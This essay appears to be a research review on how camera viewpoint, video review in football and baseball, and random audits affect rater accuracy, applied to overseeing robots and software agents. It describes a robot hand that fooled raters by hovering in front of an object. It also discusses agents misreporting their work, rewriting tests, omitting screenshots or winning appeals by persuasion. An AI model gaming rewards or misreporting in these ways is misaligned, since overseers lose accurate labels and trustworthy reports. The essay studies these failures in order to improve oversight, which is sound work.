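| Behind the line | 244 of 1,063 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |

Assistant referees who stood ahead of the offside line raised more wrong flags than those behind it, and in the matches they also missed fewer offsides. Their viewing angle would produce this pattern if most attackers were on the far side of the defender. But the match numbers are tiny, and an assistant referee who has run ahead to keep up with a fast attacker may also be more inclined to flag.

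The staged test suggests that something besides geometry contributed to the errors. Its players crossed shoulder to shoulder, so the optical error could be only a few centimetres, yet wrong flags were nearly twice as common from ahead of the line as from behind it. The mix of cases probably explains part of this difference. The attacker was offside in 40% of the situations judged from ahead but only 8% of those judged from behind, so the onside attackers seen from ahead may have been closer to the line. Assistants who stood on the line still wrongly flagged a third of onside attackers, so a perfect viewpoint would not have removed most of the errors.

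### Distance, angle and zoom

Referees choose their viewpoint as they run, and researchers disagree about the best distance for judging fouls. Mallo and colleagues examined 380 fouls that referees had awarded, and a panel considered 14.2% of those decisions wrong. In the middle of the pitch, referees made the fewest errors from 11 to 15 metres away. But the study left out incidents where the referee gave no foul, so it can't show from which positions referees miss the most fouls.

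*That was a foul!* (Vater, Schnyder and Müller, 2024) describes two studies that reached other conclusions. In Brazilian youth matches, referees were most accurate from 20 to 25 metres away. At the 2014 World Cup, referees were more likely to penalise a fair challenge from 10 to 15 metres away than from other distances, and their viewing angle had no effect.

In all three studies, the incidents varied along with the viewing position, so some incidents being harder to judge could explain the differences. Vater and colleagues avoided this problem by rebuilding 18 match incidents as animations. Ten experienced amateur referees judged each one from 5, 15 and 25 metres, and from three angles 45 degrees apart. Neither distance nor angle changed their overall accuracy, although they felt less certain at 25 metres. With only ten referees, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

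The referees recognised only 17% of the animated dives, in which a player pretends to have been fouled. They did better with slow-motion close-ups of the real incidents. Those clips differed from the animations in speed, zoom and realism, so it isn't clear which helped.

Camera angle does seem to matter for judging exact position. In an experiment described in The Conversation, a researcher staged offside situations in a laboratory. A motion-capture system recorded the players and the ball in three dimensions while ordinary cameras filmed them from several angles. Ten students judged offside from the videos, and they were more accurate with a view along the offside line or from behind the goalkeeper. From 45 degrees, an attacker to the left of the defender sometimes looked closer to the goal than he was, and an attacker to the right sometimes looked level when he was offside.

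The students also placed the kick 132 milliseconds too late on average. A player running at 8 metres per second moves about a metre in that time. A better angle on the players wouldn't correct this timing error. The researcher recommends cameras with higher frame rates for timing, and other angles for position.

In Mather and Breivik's experiment on slow motion, half of the officials saw only wide shots and the other half saw only tight shots from a different camera. The two groups didn't differ measurably in how heavy they thought the contact was, how often they called it deliberate, or what punishment they chose. But no official saw both views of an incident, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second angle adds anything to the first.

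### Who is in the frame

A camera can influence a judgement about responsibility even when it hides nothing important. In the United States, police usually film interrogations from behind the detective, facing the suspect. Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002), in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, tested how this affects jurors. They staged a shortened version of a real manslaughter trial whose main evidence was a confession that many experts consider coerced. Two cameras filmed the 30-minute confession simultaneously, one showing the suspect's face and the back of the detective's head, and the other showing both men in profile.

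Among the 205 mock jurors, 31% of those who saw the suspect-focused version voted guilty, compared with 15% of those who saw the version that showed both men equally. The judge warned some jurors not to let the camera's position influence them. Of these, 24% voted guilty after the suspect-focused version and 11% after the equal one. The gap was somewhat smaller than among the other jurors, but the groups were too small to show whether the warning had helped.

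Careful viewing didn't solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people expected to have to justify their assessment to a judge. They processed the video more thoroughly, but 75% of those who saw the suspect-focused version thought the confession was voluntary, compared with 42% of those who saw the equal-focus version.

When a third camera showed the detective's face, conviction rates were 35 percentage points lower than with the equal view. The researchers repeated this with the case of a man whom later evidence had cleared. The detective-focused version again produced fewer guilty verdicts, so more of the verdicts were correct. Nobody knows whether the same view would lead jurors to acquit guilty suspects.

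Showing both views may remove the bias. *Replicating Camera Perspective Bias in the Japanese Justice System* (Tanda, Naka and Kawahara, 2024) tested Japan's style of recording, which uses a dual presentation, and didn't find the bias in either of two experiments. However, other differences between the studies could also explain the result.

Body cameras have a related effect, because they show little of the person who wears them. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) used a body camera and a fixed camera at once to film one person bumping into another. People who watched the body-camera video thought the bump was less intentional.

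In another of their experiments, the actor deliberately did things such as kicking over a bin. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the intent at 6.4 from the fixed camera but 5.0 from a body camera that showed none of the wearer's body. When the body camera showed the wearer's arms or feet, the rating rose to 6.5. Adding the wearer's name and photograph to the video made almost no difference.

Robots often have a wrist camera that shows the object clearly but may show little of the arm. If these results apply to robots, raters might treat a collision as an accident when they watch only the wrist camera, but blame the robot when they watch from across the room. Nobody seems to have tested this. Until someone does, developers should at least use the same camera for both clips in a comparison.

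### The false grasp

A bad viewpoint does more damage when an agent trains on the resulting labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained on raters' judgments and was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object, which looked to raters as if it had a grip.

The agent could learn to do this without any notion of a camera or a rater. A hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, so raters would have preferred clips in which the two overlapped on the screen, and the reward model would have learned to score those positions highly. Moving the hand in front of the object is easier than closing the fingers around it, so training would have favoured that way of raising the score.

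A single camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. If an object is 2 metres from the camera and the hand stops 20 cm in front of it, the hand looks only about 11% larger than it would if it were touching the object (2/1.8 = 1.11). A rater could easily overlook that difference, but a second camera at the side would make the gap obvious.

The researchers drew thick white lines into the scene to help raters judge depth, instead of adding a side view. OpenAI says this solved "this particular problem" but gives no figures for how much the raters' accuracy improved. The fix was easy to make and added no viewing time, but someone first had to notice the false grasp and work out why it had fooled people.

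A second camera at right angles to the first would give more general protection, because the hand would have to be close to the object in all three dimensions to line up with it in both pictures. Even then, the fingers could surround the object without holding it. Raters could check for a grip by watching whether the object rises with the hand. In a simulation, the software can also detect directly which surfaces are touching.

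### Several cameras on one robot

Recent work on multi-camera evaluation of robots is mostly about automatic judges. No published study appears to have measured how much a second camera improves the accuracy of human raters.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports the largest gain. It trained a model to judge how far a robot had progressed with a task. The model's accuracy at telling whether an attempt had succeeded rose from 83.9% with one camera to 92.8% with several, which eliminated more than half of its errors. According to the paper, a stalled attempt was hard to tell from a finished one when something blocked the only camera, and the extra cameras helped because their views were still clear.

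A vote among several judges watching the same video would be a poor substitute for more camera angles, because an arm that hides a cup hides it from all of them.

In *AnyviewMeter* (2026), the gain was much smaller. A model estimated a robot arm's progress as it picked up, placed and stacked cups, using views from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The researchers measured how well the estimates put moments of the task in the right order, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each camera alone scored about 0.85, and averaging the two cameras' estimates raised this to 0.87. The test took its correct answers from the timing of each demonstration and didn't check whether the robot was really holding the cup, so it may understate how much a second camera helps find hidden faults.

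Averaging can also dilute the evidence from the one camera that saw the problem. *RMTL* (2026) trains a robot on the average score from six fixed cameras. The paper shows one moment when the six scores differ substantially, because the gripper may hide a cube from one camera while a wide shot loses the detail of the contact. Suppose a false grasp looks perfect from five cameras (a score of 1) and the sixth shows the gap (a score of 0). The average is still 0.83.

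A developer could report a fault whenever any view shows one, but this increases false alarms. If each of six views had an independent 5% chance of making a sound attempt look faulty, at least one view would flag 26% of sound attempts. A person who can watch all the views can do better by working out why they differ. For example, a rater who sees a gap from the side knows that the front view was misleading, and doesn't need to count how many cameras show a fault.

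### A second view of a software agent

A software agent has no physical viewpoint, but a rater may still depend on a single source of information, often the agent's own account, such as its closing message or the explanations it wrote along the way. The equivalent of a second camera angle is evidence the agent didn't write itself.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to exchange a blue jacket for a green one, and the agent reports that the exchange is complete. The shop's database may show that the agent ordered the green jacket but never opened a return for the blue one. If an agent asked to fix a program reports that all the tests pass, a rater can check by rerunning them on the saved files. For a shopping task, the rater can open the cart and check the items, sizes and delivery address.

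Comparing the system before and after the run is more useful than looking only at the final state, since the right item may already have been in the cart. The comparison can also reveal changes that nobody requested, such as a deleted file or an altered password, which a rater who checks only the requested result would miss.

This evidence is independent only if the agent can't edit or select it. Tests are weak evidence if the agent could rewrite them. Screenshots are harder to fake than a written summary, but an agent that chooses which ones to save can leave out any that show an error. A separate program should therefore collect the records after the run, using an account the agent can't access.

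Records of the final state may also fail to show that the agent read private messages on its way to the right answer, or that it skipped a confirmation the user had asked for. A log of actions shows these faults, and the computer should record it automatically instead of relying on the agent to describe what it did. An email that has already left the company's system may also have effects that don't appear in any of the company's records.

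### When another view is worth the time

Extra views help when raters are missing a fact, such as whether the cup left the table or the refund went through, but not when they have all the facts and disagree about the standard. If one rater thinks a careful robot must move slowly and another thinks it only has to avoid spills, they could still disagree after watching footage from six cameras. The Premier League's panel had clips and time for discussion, and still split four to one over Brighton's penalty appeal. In such cases, clearer instructions would help more than another camera.

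Extra views also don't correct an assumption that all the raters share. Suppose a customer asked for the fastest flight, but the raters all believe the customer wanted the cheapest. If the agent buys the cheapest ticket, the airline's records will confirm the purchase and the raters will wrongly judge it correct. They need to see the original request to catch the mistake.

Developers can test whether raters are struggling because of a limited camera view or vague instructions by giving half of them a second view of clips with known answers. If the raters with the second view are more accurate, the first view left out something they needed. If they still disagree with each other about the same clips, the instructions are probably too vague.

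Extra camera angles can add a lot of viewing time. Watching 1,000 ten-second clips takes about 2.8 hours with one camera and 16.7 hours with six, if raters watch the views one after another. Playing them side by side saves time, but raters may miss something in one view while looking at another, as assistant referees do when the passer and the defender are far apart. Two well-chosen views are likely to be a better use of raters' time than six, especially if the second is at right angles to the first or shows a close-up of the contact.

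Raters could also open the second view only when they feel unsure. This would save time on clips that are obviously good or bad, but it wouldn't have caught the false grasp, which looked like a success. If an agent could hide a failure from the main camera during a task, the second view needs to be on screen from the start.

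## Which decisions get reviewed, and who chooses them

A replay can correct a mistake only if somebody decides to watch it. Raters who choose when to look again will miss the faults they never suspected. Sports choose what to review in other ways. In football, a second official checks every major decision, and in baseball, the players can challenge a call. Each arrangement has a trigger for review and a standard for changing the original decision, and each takes time.

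### How football reviews a decision

The video assistant referee (VAR) watches the broadcast footage from a separate room. Under the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* set by the International Football Association Board (IFAB), the VAR automatically checks every possible goal, penalty and red card, including incidents where the referee let play continue. Most checks go no further, and often nobody on the pitch notices them.

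If the footage shows a probable error, the VAR describes it to the referee and recommends a review. For a factual question, such as whether a foul was inside the penalty area, the referee usually relies on the VAR's description. For a matter of judgement, such as the force of a tackle, the referee usually goes to a screen beside the pitch. Coaches and players can't request a review. Reviews have no time limit, and the referee makes the final decision.

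The referee should change the original decision only if it was a "clear and obvious error". IFAB's *VAR Handbook* (2017) tells officials to ask "was the decision clearly wrong?" rather than "was the decision correct?" The difference matters when the footage is inconclusive. The Premier League gives the example of a Newcastle goal against Arsenal in 2023-24, which stood because the VAR couldn't establish from the replays whether the ball had gone out of play beforehand. If the officials had ruled the ball out, that decision would presumably have stood too.

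Referees must also decide before they see any replay. IFAB's reason is that referees who could wait for the video would become indecisive and ask for too many reviews. The rule also lets researchers compare decisions before and after review. A rating project could do the same by recording each rater's first answer before offering slow motion or a second camera.

### How much accuracy improves

*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,195 matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, about 4.4 per match, with a median duration of 22 seconds. About one check in 12 led to a review. Of these 795 reviews, the referee went to the screen in 534 and relied on the VAR's description in the other 261. Reviews at the screen took a median of 62 seconds, and the others took 15.

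The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% before the VAR's involvement to 98.3% after it. Video review cut the error rate from 7.9% to 1.7%, removing nearly four errors in five.

Multiplying the median durations by the counts gives roughly 100 seconds of checks and 17 seconds of reviews per match, though the true averages are probably higher because a few reviews take much longer. The procedure saves time by checking every major incident quickly and reviewing only a few at length.

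The 98.3% figure somewhat overstates how well the system works. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) points out that the analysis left out "grey zone" incidents, on which a group of five to ten referees couldn't agree. The gain therefore applies to decisions with a fairly clear right answer. The matches also date from 2016 to 2018, when video review was new.

The gain appears similar in other data. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* describes an analysis of 804 early trial matches, in which accuracy rose from 93% to 98.9% and 68.8% of matches had no review. According to Echo Live's *Premier League*, the league put accuracy on key incidents at 96.4% about two thirds of the way through the 2024-25 season. The voting panel's figure for on-field decisions alone was 86%. The 96.4% presumably counts decisions after video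 review, but the two percentages may not cover the same incidents.

### Why referees nearly always change their minds

Walker and colleagues went through match reports for all 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021-22 to 2024-25. Referees went to the screen 250 times. They changed their decision 233 times and kept it 12 times. In the other five cases they hadn't seen the incident, so they had no decision to change. Excluding those five, referees changed their decision 95% of the time.

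A 95% rate fits two explanations. VARs may choose their cases well. They recommend a review only when they think the referee has made a clear error, so most of the calls that referees review on screen should be wrong. Or referees may defer to the VAR, who has just told them they probably made a mistake and who also picks the camera angle and playback speed they see first.

The Premier League panel's verdicts help to separate them, because the panel also judges whether each change was right. BBC Sport published the totals for four seasons:

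| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after video review | 116 | 110 | 108 | 105 |
| Wrongly changed | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| VAR's advice rejected by the referee | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrongly rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| VAR should have stepped in but didn't | 27 | 25 | 13 | 20 |
| All video-review errors | 38 | 31 | 18 | 25 |

Referees changed 439 decisions over the four seasons, and the panel thought 415 of those changes were right. Referees and VARs therefore agreed mostly because the decisions to review were well chosen.

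But referees seem to have trouble recognising bad advice, which they followed 24 times. They rejected advice 12 times, and the panel thought three of those rejections were mistakes. If the panel agreed with the other nine, referees followed 24 of 33 bad recommendations (73%), compared with 415 of 418 good ones (99%). The good recommendations include many on factual decisions, such as offside, for which the referee probably never went to the screen.

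A referee who follows bad advice from the VAR isn't always deferring to it, since the replay that misled the VAR could mislead the referee in the same way. But in two of the three wrong changes in 2025-26, all five panellists considered the original call correct, so these weren't close decisions that a little influence might have changed.

In a study of the top Dutch league, described by Walker and colleagues, Garretsen and colleagues found that younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more reviews, and that referees were more likely to dismiss their advice. The advice may have been worse, or referees may have given less weight to junior colleagues.

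Walker and colleagues also looked for effects of the crowd, the score and the time of the decision, and found none. With only 12 unchanged decisions to analyse, they could easily have missed an effect. Nine of the 12 concerned the home team, whose fans often sit a few yards from the screen, but the imbalance could be due to chance.

A rating project can test how far reviewers defer to the suggestion that a label is wrong. It can send them some undisputed labels with the usual message that the label may be wrong, then measure the share they change. A football league can't run this test, because it can't send referees to the screen over calls that everybody thinks were right. To avoid such deference altogether, the project can have reviewers judge the clip without telling them the first label or that anyone has questioned it.

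### Most of the remaining errors are misses

Halfway through the 2025-26 season, the panel had counted 13 video-review errors, up from 10 a year earlier. In 11 of them, the VAR had failed to recommend a review, according to BBC Sport's *VAR errors increase*. The season ended with 25 errors, including 20 failures to recommend a review. The panel found six errors in the first 100 matches of 2026-27, Sports Mole reports, a pace of about 23 per season. In one of the six, the referee looked at the screen on the VAR's recommendation but still didn't award a penalty, according to VnExpress' *20 quyết định gây tranh cãi của trọng tài Ngoại hạng Anh* (2026).

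The "clear and obvious" standard helps to explain why VARs miss errors more often than they wrongly change decisions. The standard is strict, so they let doubtful errors stand. In a match between Brentford and Newcastle, all five panellists thought the referee had wrongly refused a penalty, but only three thought the VAR should have stepped in.

The panel also found 29 errors in 2025-26 that it considered too unclear for the VAR to correct. Setting aside second yellow cards, which VARs couldn't review that season, the known on-field errors divide like this:

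| What happened to the referee's error, 2025-26 | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected after video review | 102 |
| VAR should have stepped in but didn't | 20 |
| Referee wrongly rejected the VAR's advice | 2 |
| Left alone because it wasn't clear enough | 29 |

Video review therefore corrected about two thirds of these errors (102 of 153) and overturned three correct decisions. A looser standard would probably have corrected more errors but also overturned more correct decisions.

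Football's rule-makers accept the uncorrected errors to keep matches moving. BBC Sport reports that video review delayed the average Premier League match by 47 seconds in 2025-26, down from 64 seconds two years earlier. IFAB's *Circular 32* nevertheless widens what VARs may review. They can now correct a clearly wrong second yellow card, and competitions may let them correct wrongly awarded corner kicks if this causes no delay.

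Rating projects don't have to keep a match moving, so they have less reason to protect the first decision. If the reviewer has a second camera or more time, their answer is probably better and should replace the original, even when the original wasn't clearly wrong. If the reviewer has the same evidence as the rater and is no more skilled, getting a third opinion makes more sense than favouring either of them.

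### Baseball lets the players choose

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's call of a ball or strike. A tracking system then decides whether the pitch was in the strike zone. Under the rules set out in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left gets one at the start of each extra inning. A challenge takes only 15 to 20 seconds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

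Blum reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the full season, or 4.35 per game, and overturned 5,686 calls (54%). Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

CBS Sports attributes the catchers' success to their position directly behind home plate. Pitchers are more than 50 feet away and often still moving when the ball arrives, and batters sometimes challenge out of frustration. But batters challenge called strikes and catchers challenge called balls, so catchers would have more errors to find if umpires wrongly call "ball" more often than "strike" on close pitches. That can't explain why pitchers do so much worse than catchers, since pitchers also challenge called balls.

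The success rate also depends on what a player stands to gain. Suppose winning a challenge gains the team g runs on average, losing it costs c runs because the team has one fewer left, and the player thinks the call is wrong with probability p. A challenge is worthwhile if:

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (g + c)

If the call matters as much as the lost challenge (g = c), the player should be more than 50% sure that the call is wrong before challenging it. If the call matters three times as much, 25% is enough.

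Players seem to behave roughly this way. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to June, shows that they won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter. With three balls and two strikes, when the next called pitch ends the batter's turn, they won only 38%. Teams with both challenges left won 60% in the first inning but 36% in the ninth, when an unused challenge will soon be useless. Players had less reason to be choosy by then, so their success rate could have fallen even if the umpires were no more accurate.

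### The errors nobody challenges

By mid-April, players had challenged 2.6% of called balls and strikes, and 54% of those challenges had succeeded, so 1.4% of all calls had been overturned (0.026 × 0.54 = 0.014). If umpires made about as many calls per game for the rest of the season, the full-season figures would be about 2.8% challenged and 1.5% overturned.

Neither 54% nor 1.4% is the umpires' error rate. The overall rate is:

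overall error rate = f × e₁ + (1 − f) × e₂

Here f is the share of calls that players challenge, e₁ is the error rate among those calls, and e₂ is the error rate among the rest. With the April figures, the umpires' overall error rate is 0.014 + 0.974 × e₂. That is 1.4% if every unchallenged call was right, and 7.2% if 6% of the unchallenged calls were wrong. We can't tell from the record of challenges which figure is closer to the truth.

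Baseball's tracking cameras showed about 11 wrong calls per game in 2025, before players could challenge calls. In 2026, players' challenges overturned about 2.3 calls per game. If umpires were about as accurate in both years, challenges corrected only about a fifth of the errors. The comparison is rough because the league also changed the official strike zone.

Rankings based on challenges are just as unreliable. CBS Sports praised the umpire David Rackley because players had won only five of 19 challenges against his calls. But Rackley had called 1,538 pitches, and the challenges give no information about the 1,519 that players didn't challenge. A low success rate can mean that the umpire is accurate or that the players challenged the wrong pitches.

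A project that rates AI agents would make the same mistake if it treated the error rate among disputed labels as the error rate for all its labels. Such a project usually has no equivalent of the cameras to correct the mistake.

### Choosing what raters see

Developers also have to choose which clips to show raters before rating begins, because raters can watch only a small part of what an agent does. Picking clips at random is the simplest approach and gives a fair picture of the agent's behaviour, but raters may spend much of their time on pairs where the better clip is obvious.

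In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried to pick more informative pairs of clips. They trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which those models disagreed most about which clip a person would prefer. In some tasks this made the agent worse. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found that the same method did no better than random choice on Atari games and slowed updates to the reward model. They went back to choosing clips at random, although they still thought choosing by uncertainty would be ideal if the estimates were good enough.

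Better estimates may help, but even with accurate ones, a method that seeks out pairs on which models disagree is likely to collect more wrong labels. Models often disagree because the two clips are nearly equal in quality, and people find such pairs hard to judge too.

The other weakness is that models trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. If raters have consistently approved of a robot hand that only appears to hold an object, every reward model will predict a high score for it. Because the models agree, the developer won't send those clips for another review. The developer could also use a second camera to check the clips with the highest predicted scores, because training pushes the agent towards high-scoring behaviour.

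Raters' own doubts could also trigger a review. A project could send clips marked "can't tell" to someone with a side view or a slower replay instead of discarding them. This should recover some informative clips that were just hard to see, but it won't catch raters' confident errors.

### Letting someone appeal

A project could also let a second party contest labels, as baseball players contest calls. The second party might be another rater, an AI model that has read the whole run, or the agent itself. To limit frivolous appeals, the project could follow baseball's example by giving each party a few appeals and counting only the failed ones against that limit.

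Baseball also has interested parties on both sides, since batters look for pitches wrongly called strikes and catchers look for pitches wrongly called balls. A procedure that lets only one side appeal corrects only one kind of error.

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 runs, of which 200 are faulty, catches 80% of the faults and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of the sound runs. The rater makes 40 misses and 80 false alarms. Now suppose the agent can appeal whenever the rater reports a fault. It appeals all 80 false alarms, and a reviewer corrects 60 of them:

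| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| After appeals by the agent only | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The number of errors halves, but two thirds of the remaining errors favour the agent, up from one third. This result also assumes that the agent never talks the reviewer out of a correct fault report. A second model could look for faults that the rater missed and contest those decisions.

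Appeals are safest when their outcome doesn't depend on persuasion. In baseball, for example, a tracking system decides a player's challenge. An agent that appeals to a human reviewer could learn to write convincing appeals, especially if training rewards it for winning. Using a software test or a contact sensor in a simulator to decide the appeal reduces this risk, provided the agent can't alter the test or sensor.

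### Why a random audit is needed too

The Premier League's panel finds missed interventions only because it also reviews incidents where the VAR did not intervene, but it never sees fouls that nobody noticed. A rating project can do better by reviewing a random sample of the labels that no one has questioned.

Suppose a project has 10,000 labels. Raters, models or appeals have flagged 500 of them, and a review finds that 200 of the 500 are wrong. The project then audits 400 of the other 9,500 at random and finds 16 errors:

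| | Labels | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 40% | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 380 |
| All | 10,000 | 900 | 216 | 5.8% | 580 |

The overall error rate is about 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.0% to 7.6%. Dividing the 216 known errors by the 900 checked labels would give 24%, which is far too high because the project checked every flagged label but only about one in 24 of the others. Without the audit, the project would have found about 200 errors but not known that nearly twice as many remained.

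The audit needs to be larger if a rare fault would be serious. As a rule of thumb, if an audit of n labels finds no errors of a given kind, their true rate is probably below 3/n. So 300 labels with no such errors are enough to rule out a rate above about 1%, but not a rate of one in 1,000.

The auditor also needs better evidence than the original rater had. An auditor who watches the false grasp from the same front camera will probably approve it too, and so record the wrong label as correct.

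## How well people catch errors in software agents' work

Reviewers can miss faults even when they have good evidence. Those who check software agents' work don't have to follow fast motion, but in experiments with agents that write code or browse the web, they caught only about 40% to 65% of the faults and were often confident about work they had wrongly approved.

### Code that passes its tests

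In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, one that no failed check or error message reveals. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent, and they handed in the code when they were satisfied with it.

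The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant. It also reflects misses but not false alarms, so it isn't enough to calculate d′ for these programmers.

People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a defect, and their average confidence was nearly as high after misses as after successes. A developer would therefore gain little by giving more weight to labels from confident raters.

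People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings helped only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call all their work thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them, but they must have spent some of it repairing the defect, which only people who had noticed it could do. They were also not typing for 62% of the time when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that measured raters' diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore give lower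 scores to those who caught the defect. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successes from failures.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For this kind of work, a project would probably do better recruiting raters who know the subject than raters who have used many agents.

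### Where the checking broke down

Nearly everyone checked something. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required tests. The 43 failures came about in different ways:

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
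| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To try that test, participants had to think that the agent might have mishandled refunds. Many instead asked the agent to check its own code, without saying what to look for.

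A rater only has to notice faults, not fix them. People noticed 32 of 71 defects (45%), including four they couldn't fix.

After participants saw how well their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check than before, but they more often tested a relevant requirement and understood the result. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement also fits the evidence from baseball and offside training that people judge better after learning which decisions they got wrong.

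An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failing tests, but one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the effect is real, a project that plants obvious faults to keep raters alert would have to plant them often.

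### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays a log of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. The pizza mistake happened after a participant added two side dishes to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart held only two.

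In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. It did this six times, and three participants noticed. Whether some other results counted as errors depended on what the user wanted. One participant received five of the six relevant recipes, noticed that one was missing, and decided that five were enough.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to supporting screenshots. The third was a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as which kind of museum ticket the user wanted. The full log was always available too. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

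| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People caught more wrong answers with the linked text than with the flowchart, but they also rejected more correct ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, was about 1.0 with the text and 1.1 with the flowchart, so the text may only have made them more suspicious. People did better on both counts with the checklist, although they spent about two minutes longer on each answer. The checklist's questions may also have been easier, because each design had its own three tasks, and a difference of three answers between designs could easily be due to chance.

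Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart may make this mistake more likely, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how badly the agent carried out one of them.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the log and highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of only two answers out of 48.

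The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from people accepting two more correct answers. They identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log.

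The checklist's ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own log, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, a green tick appeared beside it. A checklist based on independent records might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

### What developers do in practice

Developers who use agents for their own work also take shortcuts when checking them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking at the end, and often judged the agent by its plan, relied on passing tests or skimmed the output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least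 about, including one who released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

The developers were more careful when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. An agent asked to fix one problem might change something else, and the developer then had to review everything again.

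The silent-defect experiment shows why passing tests are weak evidence. Judging an agent by its plan is also risky. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log.

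A report can reasonably leave out some details, such as every file the agent opened. Reports were equally complete whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a short report isn't a warning sign. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A developer who compares the report with the plan could therefore be reassured precisely when the agent had departed from it.

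### How often people approve an agent's requests

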